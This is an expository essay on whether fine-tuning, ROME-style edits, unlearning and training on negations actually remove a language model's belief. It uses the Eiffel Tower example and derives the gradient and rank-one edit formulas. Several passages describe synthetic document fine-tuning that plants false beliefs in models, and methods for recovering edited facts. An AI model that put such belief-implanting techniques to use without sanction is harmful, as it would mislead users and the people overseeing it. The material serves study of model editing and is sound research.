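A language model's next-token probabilities must sum to one, so any probability that training takes away from "Paris" has to go to other tokens. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) finds that much of it moves to closely related continuations that were already likely, and that the underlying knowledge remains. In the tower example, the model might start to output "the French capital".

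A model's lack of an opinion can therefore appear only as probability spread across several answers, an explicit "I don't know", or answers that vary between occasions. All of these can have other causes.

A model may split its probability among phrases that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "the French capital", so the experimenter has to add up the probabilities of all phrases that name the same city. Even an equal split among different cities doesn't necessarily indicate ignorance. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) compares abstention by machines with suspension of judgement in philosophy, and distinguishes a lack of evidence from cases such as a fair lottery, where someone can know exactly how the lottery works and still have no view on which ticket will win.

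A model can learn to say "I don't know" without losing the belief, so that answer alone doesn't show removal. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on when models decline to answer, defines abstention as a refusal to answer and includes refusals to give harmful information, where the model may know the answer. The format of the question can also lead a model to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) adds "Unknown" to the options in a multiple-choice question, or replaces that word with "Indeterminate", to separate the effect of the prompt from real uncertainty. An experimenter should therefore compare the trained model's abstentions about the tower with its abstentions about other landmarks in the same format.

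Varying answers are the most ambiguous sign, because a layered model also says "Paris" on some occasions and "Rome" on others. The Harper identity, which defines contraction in terms of revision, helps to separate the two cases. If r is again "The tower is in Rome", the belief to give up is ¬r, and the identity becomes:

K − ¬r = K ∩ (K * r)

K contains what the model believed before training, and K * r contains what it would believe if Rome had fully replaced Paris. Their overlap contains neither "The tower is in Paris" nor "The tower is in Rome", but it does contain "The tower is in Paris or Rome", which follows from either, and everything the change doesn't affect, such as "The tower is made of iron". An agnostic model asserts only this overlap in every context, while a layered model asserts K in some contexts and K * r in others.

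A careless scoring rule can therefore make layering look like removal. If we credit a layered model only with the claims it asserts in every context, we get the same overlap, and the model appears to have no opinion about the city. To avoid this, the experimenter has to record how confident the model is within each context. For example, on ten prompts about the tower, an agnostic model might give Paris and Rome a probability of 0.5 each every time. A layered model might give Paris 0.95 and Rome 0.05 on five of the prompts, and the reverse on the other five. Both models average 0.5 for each city, but only the layered one is confident on each prompt.

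Another check is to sample many answers to exactly the same prompt. The agnostic model will name both cities, whereas the layered model will mostly repeat one city until the context changes. Each sample needs a fresh conversation, because once an agnostic model has happened to write "Rome", that word becomes part of its input and later text may be consistent with it, such as a description of a walk to the Colosseum.

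### Many possible worlds and two ways to express confidence

The closure test requires knowing the correct answers, and for removal there may not be a single correct set. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds. If we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Denying a true fact usually leaves many possibilities open too. If a model accepts that the Eiffel Tower is not in Paris, it has to divide its probability among Lyon, Rome and every other place. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to our own, but it is often unclear which world that is.

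Training on "Rome" specifies the tower's city but not whether the tower has always stood there (which calls for a revision) or has moved there (which calls for an update). Hase and colleagues add that a typical edit comes without a source or other context that would help decide between the two. The right conclusion also depends on what the model already believed. Experimenters should therefore ask the model about relevant background beliefs before training, and base the closure test on consequences that hold in every plausible scenario, such as the tower being in Italy.

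Hase and colleagues' own solution is to build an artificial world in which the right answers are known. They decide how some facts make others more likely, so that someone who studied at a school of architecture, for instance, will probably be an architect. They then train a language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fit a Bayesian model, which updates its probabilities by the rules of probability theory, to the same sentences. When they edit a fact, the Bayesian model provides the exact probability that the language model should now give to related facts. The drawback is that this world is much simpler than the one commercial models learn about.

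A separate problem is that a model's token probabilities and its words can express different degrees of confidence. If a model answers "Rome, but I'm only guessing", the probability of the token "Rome" may still be close to 100 percent. An experimenter who reads the probabilities will then record a replacement, while one who reads the whole sentence will record a suspension of judgement. Changing one measure can also distort the other. Hase and colleagues observe that raising the probability of a complete hedged answer to 100 percent necessarily raises the probability of the city's name at the start of it to 100 percent too.

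Nobody knows which measure reflects what a given model believes, so always using the same one would not solve this. Training on human ratings encourages models to state their uncertainty or hide it, and on some benchmarks it makes their raw probabilities less accurate. Experimenters can at least report both measures and treat a disagreement between them as a result. They can also ask the model to make decisions that depend on the tower's city, such as which airport to fly to for a visit.

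### Withdrawing a reason without withdrawing the conclusion

A person who loses one reason for a belief can still be right to hold it if they have another. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether language models take such remaining reasons into account. In their simplest task, they prompt the model to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. In the next message, they withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. The answer should stay the same if B also has the highest score and change otherwise.

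The researchers tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by present standards. All of them answered the initial question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right on average 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 percent when it should stand. A model would show this pattern if it abandoned an answer whenever someone withdrew support for it, without weighing the remaining evidence.

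The gap was also large on FOLIO, a set of logic problems (30.9 percent against 81.3), but it was reversed on bAbI, which tests how well models keep track of a changing situation (64.5 against 56.4). When the models wrote out a short chain of reasoning first, their accuracy on the simple task rose to 74.5 percent for answers that should stand. In some of the remaining errors, the model misread a candidate's loss of priority as exclusion and compared only the other two. Telling the models to review the remaining evidence improved results by only 3.2 percentage points on average across four tasks.

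Park and colleagues distinguish withdrawing a statement Q from adding its negation while keeping Q, which produces a contradiction. They take a sentence out of a belief base and ask whether the conclusion still follows from what is left. But their main experiment tests reasoning in context, not changes to weights, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning removes a belief. The original evidence and the model's first answer remain in the conversation, and the model has to disregard part of what it can still read. The results do give a reason to be cautious about tests that withdraw a claim in the prompt, since a model may drop "Rome" merely because someone questioned one of the reasons for it.

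### Training as a sequence of belief changes

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) connects AGM with weights more directly by describing training itself as belief change. It does this for simple networks whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Each input stands for a sentence that is true or false, so each combination of inputs describes a possible world. The network's belief set is the set of sentences that are true in every world for which it outputs 1. Every training step that changes an output therefore changes the belief set.

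In one example, a network learns to output 1 when at least two of its three inputs, a, b and c, are 1. At first it outputs 1 for every input, which corresponds to believing only logical truths. It then comes to believe a ∨ b ∨ c, later a ∨ b, and finally the target rule, (a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c).

Aravanis proves that a revision followed by a contraction can reproduce every such step:

Kᵢ₊₁ = (Kᵢ * φᵢ) − ψᵢ

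The same two operations work throughout training, and they satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for revision and a matching set for contraction. The proof assumes that as the network trains toward any later state, it loses disagreements with that state and never gains new ones. For outputs of 0 and 1, this means no answer changes and then changes back. Aravanis regards this as common in practice but not guaranteed.

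The theorem cannot predict what a new training example will do, because Aravanis constructs the sentences φᵢ and ψᵢ from the network's outputs before and after each step. The demonstrations are also tiny. One is the three-input network, and the other is a network that learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 30 images of 100 pixels each. The assumption that answers never change back excludes one of the main signs of layering, the return of an old answer during later training.

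A deeper difficulty in extending the approach to language models is that the formalism doesn't specify when two outputs are claims about the same fact. In this approach, a network gives one output for each input, and its belief set describes which inputs lead to a 1. "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "Plan a weekend around the Eiffel Tower" are different inputs, so a function that gives Rome for one and Paris for the other is consistent. The two answers contradict each other only if we interpret both as claims about where the tower is.

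## What a weight update does to the old answer

AGM defines removal and replacement by their results and does not specify how an agent achieves them. A developer who trains a model to answer "Rome" performs neither operation directly. The training procedure computes a change to the weights, and the effect on "Paris" depends on that change. We can calculate this effect by hand for a single prompt or a single layer.

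### Fine-tuning on one prompt

The last layer of a language model computes a score z_j for every token j in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Fine-tuning lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target token. With "Rome" as the target, the loss is:

L = −log p_Rome = −z_Rome + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

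To find how the loss depends on each score, we differentiate. The first term contributes −1 for the target and 0 for every other token. The second contributes exp(z_j) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ), which is p_j. The gradient is therefore:

∂L/∂z_j = p_j − 1[j = target]

The bracket equals 1 for the target and 0 otherwise. Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so the target's score rises by the step size times 1 − p_target, and each rival's score falls by the step size times its current probability. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use the same expression for the gradient in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* to analyse edits that have to carry over from one language to another.

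The update lowers the score of "Paris" the most because "Paris" is currently the most probable alternative to the new answer, not because the formula identifies it as the old belief. The update would lower the score of "Lyon" by the same amount if "Lyon" had the same probability.

As an illustration, suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, "Rome" 0.02, and a third token, which stands for everything else, 0.08. Suppose also that we can adjust the scores directly. One step of size 1 changes them by −0.90, +0.98 and −0.08. To find the new probabilities, we multiply each old probability by the exponential of its score's change:

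- Paris: 0.90 × exp(−0.90) ≈ 0.366
- Rome: 0.02 × exp(0.98) ≈ 0.053
- Other: 0.08 × exp(−0.08) ≈ 0.074

These add up to 0.493. Dividing each by that total gives about 0.74 for "Paris", 0.11 for "Rome" and 0.15 for the rest. The third token gained probability even though its score fell, because the score for "Paris" fell much further. Repeating the step gives the following illustrative figures.

| Steps taken | Paris | Rome | Other | Next rise in Rome's score |
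|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The updates shrink as the new answer becomes likely. After ten steps, the next step raises the score of "Rome" by only a twelfth as much as the first did, and it also lowers the score of "Paris" by less. "Paris" is still the second most likely answer. If the steps are small and the scores move independently, it will stay ahead of the remaining answers, because each step lowers its score by less as its lead over them shrinks. In a real model the scores depend on shared weights, so the order can change.

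Developers often stop training at about this point. Meng and colleagues used early stopping and the Adam optimiser in the fine-tuning they compared with ROME. Adam divides each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so the slowdown is less sharp than in the table.

### How far the change reaches

A model computes its scores for every prompt from the same weights, so a training step that raises the score of "Rome" for one prompt also changes the scores for other prompts.

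To see by how much, let m(x) be the log-odds of "Rome" over "Paris" for a prompt x, which is z_Rome − z_Paris, or log(p_Rome / p_Paris). For simplicity, assume these are the only two candidates. If θ stands for all the weights and η for the step size, one step on the trained prompt x changes the weights by:

Δθ = η (1 − p_Rome) ∇m(x)

The gradient ∇m(x) lists how sensitive the log-odds are to each weight. For a small step, the log-odds for another prompt x′ change by the sum, over all weights, of the weight's change times the sensitivity of m(x′) to that weight:

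Δm(x′) ≈ η (1 − p_Rome) ∇m(x′) · ∇m(x)

Dividing by the change for the trained prompt itself gives the share s of the shift that reaches x′:

s ≈ ∇m(x′) · ∇m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖²

The share is close to 1 if both prompts depend on the same weights in the same way, and it is 0 if their gradients are perpendicular. If the share is negative, training on "Rome" makes "Paris" more likely in the other context. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this idea to study why models refuse harmless requests. It gives the general version for a whole vocabulary and credits that version to Ren and Sutherland.

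One update can leave a model with two answers. In the example above, the log-odds of "Rome" against "Paris" start at log(0.02 / 0.90), or about −3.8. Suppose training continues until "Rome" is 200 times as probable as "Paris". The log-odds are then +5.3, a total shift of 9.1. The table shows the result for four contexts that all started at −3.8.

| Share of the shift received | Log-odds afterwards | Probability of Rome, counting only Rome and Paris |
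|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3.8 | 2% |
| 40% | −0.2 | 46% |
| 60% | +1.7 | 84% |
| 100% | +5.3 | 99.5% |

"Paris" is still the more likely answer in the context that receives 40 percent, but "Rome" is in the one that receives 60 percent. The switch happens at 42 percent here, but this threshold depends on the context's starting value. A prompt that also mentions the Champ de Mars might start at −6 and would then need 66 percent.

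Uneven overlap between contexts is therefore enough to produce layering with a single set of weights and a single update, without a second, hidden store of beliefs. The update also weakened "Paris" in the 40 percent context, even though the answer there stayed the same, so a test that records only the top answer would miss most of the change.

Training longer on the same prompt is an inefficient fix. To bring a context with a 20 percent share to even odds, the log-odds for the trained prompt would have to rise by 19, to +15.2. If we adjust the two scores directly with a step size of 1, reaching +5.3 takes about 100 steps, but reaching +15.2 takes about two million, because each update is smaller than the last. Training on other texts whose gradients overlap more with the less affected contexts should work much better. This may be partly why synthetic document fine-tuning uses tens of thousands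 of different documents.

The calculation assumes that the shares stay constant throughout training. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that the relative influence of one input on another stays roughly stable when a language model is fine-tuned, which supports the assumption as an approximation. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier researchers assumed without proof that a fine-tuned model stays close enough to the original for such approximations to hold. It proves that developers can ensure this by adding a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained model. Without the penalty, a context that receives 40 percent of the first step may receive a different share of later ones.

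### Gradient overlap between facts

The same reasoning applies to facts that follow from the new one. When someone asks which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the model's answer depends on the log-odds of "Italy" over "France". Training on "Rome" raises these log-odds only to the extent that their gradient overlaps with the gradient for "Rome" over "Paris". Whether the model also answers "Italy" therefore depends on how pre-training arranged the weights.

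Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested whether overlap predicts which related facts change. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y))

Here q_x and a_x are the question and original answer for the edited fact, and q_y and a_y are those for a related fact. Unlike the share s, GradSim does not depend on the lengths of the gradients, so it indicates whether two facts respond to the same weight changes, but not how strongly.

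The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with ROME and its successor MEMIT. One edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, from which the model should infer that he speaks Arabic. Answers about related facts tended to improve more when the GradSim between the edited fact and the related fact was higher, with correlations of up to 0.85. The researchers found no significant correlation for facts that the edit should have left unchanged.

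Three kinds of failure fit the idea that overlap matters more than logic:

- **Negation.** After the edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated sentences were very similar, so raising the answer for one raised it for the other.
- **Repeating the new answer.** When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, a model might answer "Syria". Its gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edited fact's gradient than the one for "Arabic" was.
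- **Other languages.** In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, GradSim between the two languages was mostly near zero, and edits rarely carried over.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not establish a cause. They also found that the gradients for three wordings of one fact were distributed similarly across the layers, and took this as a sign that the fact is stored in specific weights. This evidence is weaker than the correlations, because two gradients can be equally large in every layer and still point in different directions. Training on one wording would then have little effect on the other.

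### How ROME writes a new answer

Because ROME computes its change to the weights from a formula, we can follow the old answer exactly.

The feed-forward network in each layer contains two matrices. The first, together with a simple nonlinear function, turns a token's activations into a vector k. The second, W, turns k into a vector v = Wk, which the layer adds to the token's activations. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that returns a value v when given a key k. Park, Kim and Jo (2025) explain in *SUIT* that the key represents the subject, and the value represents the relation and the object. In our example, the key represents the Eiffel Tower, and the value carries the information that it is in Paris.

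An edit with ROME has three steps. The first is to find the key, k*. The researchers run the model on the subject's name preceded by each of 50 random token sequences, then average the vectors that the first matrix produces at the name's last token.

The second step is to find a new value, v*. Gradient descent searches for a vector that makes "Rome" probable when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the tower as the same kind of thing. The main term of this objective is again the cross-entropy loss, so the old answer affects it only by competing with "Rome" for probability. SUIT instead looks for one direction in the activations that supports the new answer and another that supports the old one, then swaps their strengths, which by design makes the old answer less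 likely.

The third step is to change W so that it returns v* for k* and disturbs other entries as little as possible. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the existing keys, and V a matrix whose columns are their values. ROME assumes that pre-training has already made W the best fit, in the sense of least squared error:

W KKᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ should minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, set out the derivation in full. With C = KKᵀ and a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, which enforce the constraint, the solution must satisfy:

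Ŵ C = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

Subtracting the equation for W leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λ k*ᵀ, so Ŵ = W + Λ k*ᵀC⁻¹. The constraint Ŵk* = v* then fixes Λ, and the result is:

Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Nobody has a list of all the keys a model uses, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The change to W is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

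### What the edited layer returns for other keys

To find what happens in another context, we multiply Ŵ by its key, k′:

Ŵk′ = Wk′ + λ(v* − Wk*)

λ = k*ᵀC⁻¹k′ / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

The layer returns its original output plus a fraction λ of the change made at k*. The formula for λ has the same form as the one for the share s in fine-tuning, but uses keys instead of gradients and includes C⁻¹ as a weighting.

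A two-dimensional illustration shows where the old answer can survive. Let C be the identity matrix I, and let k* = (1, 0) and k′ = (0.6, 0.8). Write e₁ for the key (1, 0) and e₂ for the key (0, 1), and suppose that We₁ = v_old and We₂ = 0.5 v_old. Before the edit, the layer returns v_old for both contexts:

Wk* = v_old

Wk′ = 0.6 v_old + 0.8 × 0.5 v_old = v_old

Since λ = 0.6, the edited layer returns:

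Ŵk* = v*

Ŵk′ = v_old + 0.6 (v* − v_old) = 0.4 v_old + 0.6 v*

The edit has completely replaced the old value at k*, but it leaves a mixture at k′. The remaining 0.4 v_old comes from the second column of W, which the edit did not change because k* has no component along e₂. An experimenter who tested only k* would find no trace of the old value in this layer, even though any context that uses e₂ alone can still retrieve half of it.

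The matrix C makes the overlap depend on which directions ordinary text uses. Suppose C in the example instead has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, so the two coordinates tend to be active together. Then λ at k′ falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the layer returns 0.8 v_old + 0.2 v*. Verma and colleagues explain that C⁻¹ steers the edit away from directions that existing memories use heavily. This protects other facts, but also the old answer in any context whose key lies along one of those directions.

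Where λ = 0, the edit changes nothing. The Louvre's key should overlap little with the tower's, so the edited model can still place the Louvre in Paris. It may also still list the Eiffel Tower when someone asks for the sights of Paris, because that question makes the model look up "Paris", and the edit changed the result of looking up "Eiffel Tower". A small λ therefore leads to both good locality and missing consequences. Nothing in the formula distinguishes a fact that should stay the same from a consequence that should change.

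A large λ doesn't guarantee the right consequences either. A token's activations depend only on the tokens up to and including it, so every prompt that begins "The Eiffel Tower" produces the same key at "Tower". The layer then returns nearly the same new value whether the rest of the prompt is about the city, the country or the architect. The search for v* rewarded only "Rome", so the model will answer "Italy" only if the vector that leads to "Rome" also happens to lead to "Italy". Editing in the consequences as well helps. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used logical rules to generate related facts and added them to the edits, which raised the rate of correct inferences after MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B from 18.6 to 58.7 percent.

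### Measured overlaps

Hu and colleagues calculated λ for pairs drawn from 128 facts in eleven models with up to 13 billion parameters. Most values were close to zero, and they were closer in larger models, but every layer contained some exceptions. In four models, the first-layer value for the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95, so an edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. In GPT-J's first layer, the value for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" was 1.00, although different companies make the two systems. ROME normally edits middle layers, where different pairs overlap.

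These small overlaps add up over repeated edits. Each new edit moves the output for an existing fact by that edit's λ times that edit's change, so a fact that one edit barely affects can drift a long way after hundreds of edits.

Verma and colleagues measured λ between languages in Llama 3.1 8B. For an edit made in English, λ for the German version of the same fact peaked at about 0.4 near the twelfth of 32 layers. For Hindi and Urdu, it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. So after an English edit to the tower's location, the edited layer would return almost its original output for a question in Hindi.

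The key-value picture also helps explain why plain fine-tuning spread the new answer to neighbouring subjects so much more than ROME did. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is gkᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to the layer's output, so a gradient step is also a rank-one change. Its effect at another key k′ is proportional to kᵀk′, as if C were the identity, with no correction for heavily used directions. Hu and colleagues found that the keys of different subjects in two Llama 3 models were mostly close to perpendicular after weighting by C, but showed no such tendency without it. In practice, fine-tuning sums these changes over many tokens and Adam rescales them, so the comparison is only approximate.

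### How MEMIT and AlphaEdit differ

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduce in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands of facts at once. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes how it relates to ROME: both aim to store new associations while preserving old ones, but ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error. If the columns of K₁ are the keys of the edited facts, and those of R are the changes needed in their values, MEMIT's update to one layer is:

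Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C is an average over ordinary text multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight the old associations receive.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to guarantee that old associations don't change at all. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and computes a projection P that removes every direction in the span of these keys. Multiplying an update Δ by P makes ΔPK₀ = 0, so the edited layer returns exactly its old output for each of these keys.

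For a single edit to a single layer, we can use the same formula for the share of the change that each method delivers at k′.

| Method | Share delivered at k′ | Share delivered at k* |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | k*ᵀC⁻¹k′ / k*ᵀC⁻¹k* | Exactly 1 |
| MEMIT | k*ᵀC⁻¹k′ / (1 + k*ᵀC⁻¹k*) | Less than 1 |
| AlphaEdit | k*ᵀPk′ / (1 + k*ᵀPk*) | Less than 1 |

Because of the extra 1 in the denominator, MEMIT leaves some of the old value even at k*. In the two-dimensional illustration with C = 0.1 I, it would make 91 percent of the change at k* and 55 percent at k′. MEMIT compensates in part by spreading the edit over several layers (six in GPT-J). It starts at the lowest of these and works upwards. At each layer, it measures how far the activations still are from their target, then writes part of the remaining difference.

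AlphaEdit's share is zero for every preserved key. If e₂ in the illustration were one of the preserved directions, the second column of W would be certain to keep its 0.5 v_old, the part that let the old answer survive at k′. AlphaEdit also treats all 100,000 sampled facts as facts to keep. If one of them says that Gustave Eiffel's best-known work stands in Paris, the method protects it as firmly as it protects the location of the Louvre, although an agent who accepted "Rome" would have to give it up.

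The guarantee is only approximate. Almost no direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the sampled keys use it, is at most 0.01. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, the locality score fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent with AlphaEdit and to 51.6 percent with MEMIT.

### From one layer to the whole network

Within the single matrix it edits, ROME replaces the old value at k*, mixes old and new values at nearby keys, and leaves the old value unchanged at keys with no overlap. This follows from the algebra, but a model's belief about the Eiffel Tower depends on more than one matrix.

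Because the layers' outputs add up, an edit to one layer has to outweigh any other layers that favour "Paris". Suppose three layers each add one unit for "Paris", and the model names the city with the larger total. An edit changes the first layer's contribution to three units for "Rome", so "Rome" wins by three to two on the trained prompt. In a context where λ = 0.6 for that layer and the other two contribute as before, the first layer adds 1.8 units for "Rome" and 0.4 for "Paris". The model then gives the old answer, because "Paris" wins by 2.4 to 1.8. If the first layer had been the only source, "Rome" would have won by 1.8 to 0.4.

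We can't tell from a successful edit how many such sources there are. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle layer could store a given fact equally well. If so, writing "Rome" into a layer shows that the layer can hold the fact, but not that "Paris" was there before. Verma and colleagues also caution that the layer where a method writes may not be where the model stores the fact.

The change may also point in the wrong direction for another context. The edit always adds a multiple of the same vector, v* − Wk*, which ROME found using one prompt. Verma and colleagues computed the vector that each alternative wording would have needed and measured the part perpendicular to the supplied vector. No value of λ can provide that part. For English paraphrases of 21 facts, its length averaged 72 percent of the supplied vector's. The average rose to 83 percent for reversed sentences, such as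 "Y is the capital of X" for "The capital of X is Y", and to between 83 and 103 percent for translations.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to represent the same fact more similarly across languages. For edits made in English, the average λ for German rose from 0.21 to 0.86, but the share of German cases in which the new answer became more probable than the old one fell from 73 to 61 percent. For Urdu, λ rose from 0.02 to 0.52 and that share rose from 47 to 59 percent. Across the four other languages they tested, the correlation between the error at the edited layer and the loss of effectiveness in the model's answers was only 0.11 to 0.22. The algebra therefore describes the edited layer's output much better than it predicts the model's answers.

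A ROME edit adds a rank-one term to a weight matrix, so anyone who has kept that term can subtract it to restore the original matrix. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) could often recover the old answer without knowing what the edit was, by discarding the strongest components of the edited matrix.

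## Training on negated statements and training to forget

A developer may want a model to stop believing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris without teaching it another location. The developer could fine-tune the model on a denial, "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris", or train it to answer "Paris" less often, as most unlearning methods do. Neither method supplies a replacement such as "Rome", so both look closer to contraction than ordinary fine-tuning does.

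### What a denial trains

Fine-tuning on a sentence adds up one cross-entropy term for each token, given the tokens before it. For the denial, the last three terms are:

− log p(not | The Eiffel Tower is)

− log p(in | The Eiffel Tower is not)

− log p(Paris | The Eiffel Tower is not in)

Training on "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" makes the model more likely to predict "Paris" after "not in". It also makes the model less likely to continue "The Eiffel Tower is" with "in", so it will begin the old assertion less often. But if a prompt already contains "The Eiffel Tower is in", no term of the loss directly lowers the probability of "Paris" as the next word. That probability can fall only through generalisation, since the model uses the same weights to process both "is in" and "is not in".

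Because of those shared weights, training on a negated sentence can also make the model more likely to assert the original claim. Qin and colleagues found that a sentence and its negation had very similar gradients. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "is in" and 0.30 after "is not in". Training on the negated sentence raises the second probability to 0.95, which shifts the log-odds of "Paris" by 3.8. If half of this shift reaches the first prompt, the probability of "Paris" there rises from 0.90 to 0.98.

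A model can learn to predict "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is not in" in two ways. It can learn to treat the denial as true, or it can ignore "not" and recall the city it already associates with the tower, which leaves the old belief intact. Models often ignore negation even without such training. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models repeated the original answer under negation in 37 to 71 percent of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain.

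They also found that attention heads and feed-forward neurons jointly implement negation by suppressing the original answer and promoting another from the same category, such as "Paris" for the question about Spain. Training on "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" works against that suppression, so it could make the model worse at handling "not" without changing its belief about the tower. Yoon and colleagues propose a training objective to improve the handling of negation, which requires a larger shift away from the original answer when the model was more confident in it. This reduced the failures with less damage to general abilities than standard fine-tuning, but the objective doesn't train the model to deny any particular fact.

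Models do seem to have the components needed for better generalisation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models which answer negated questions wrongly still contain components that process the negation correctly. Attention in the late layers overrides these components by promoting simple shortcuts, and disabling that attention greatly improved accuracy. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the more prominent mechanism builds a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. Training on a single denial doesn't require the model to use this mechanism, because the shortcut predicts "Paris" just as well.

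A longer text makes the shortcut less useful. If the next sentence describes tourists leaving Paris to see the tower, ignoring "not" no longer helps to predict the text. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides some evidence that training on documents can link a claim with its negation, though it trained models on false claims instead of negations. Synthetic document fine-tuning on a false claim tended to lower the model's belief in negations of it, especially where that belief had been strong. The effect was consistent across three sets of documents in a model with 3 billion parameters. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it appeared fully in one experiment and partially in two.

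### Denials outside the sentence

"The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" puts the negation inside the sentence. External negation puts it in front of a complete assertion, as in "It is not true that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Training on the external form raises the probability of "Paris" directly after "the Eiffel Tower is in", and only the prefix "It is not true that" distinguishes this context from the plain assertion. We should therefore expect even more of the change to carry over to the assertion than with internal negation.

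Sullivan (2024), in *It is not True that Transformers are Inductive Learners*, tested whether models learn how prefixes such as "it is not true that" change a sentence's meaning. Models fine-tuned on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, effectively ignored these prefixes. Despite extensive further training, several failed to learn the law of the excluded middle, that either a sentence or its negation is true, for even one prefix. The models that did learn it could not extend it to similar prefixes. The result is mainly of historical interest because these were encoder and encoder-decoder models, which are older designs than current chat models. *This is not a Dataset* (2023), a benchmark of about 400,000 true and false sentences, had already shown that fine-tuning on negative sentences improves performance on them but generalises poorly.

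A disclaimer at the top of a document works like external negation for everything below it. Slocum and colleagues added one to each of their synthetic documents, stating that developers had inserted the text to make language models believe something false. In another version, the disclaimer also identified which parts were false. Both versions weakened belief in claims the researchers call egregious, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. The claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would probably count as egregious. Models easily spotted the disclaimers when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, so poor reading comprehension does not explain why they still believed the plausible claims.

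One variant did prevent the belief from forming. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which an initial instruction called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer expressed the belief. The same instruction was less effective in a document. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers, though they gave no evidence for this from inside the network. A document debunking a claim usually repeats it many times, so fine-tuning on an article that explains at length why people wrongly place the tower in Paris could reinforce "Paris".

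### Experiments that edit in a negated fact

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, directly tested how negation affects editing. In one example, the unedited model gives French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. They edited models with either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or the same sentence with "is not", then prompted them with "is" or "is not". The edited models tended to answer "English" in all four combinations. In tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, models edited with affirmative sentences failed the negated prompts for all nine editing methods and all four datasets.

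For our question, the most damaging result comes from combining a negated edit with an affirmative prompt. A model that believes Darrieux's mother tongue is French should already accept that it is not English. In AGM, revising by a sentence the agent already believes changes nothing, as long as the agent's beliefs are consistent. But here, training the model on the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English led it to say that it is English.

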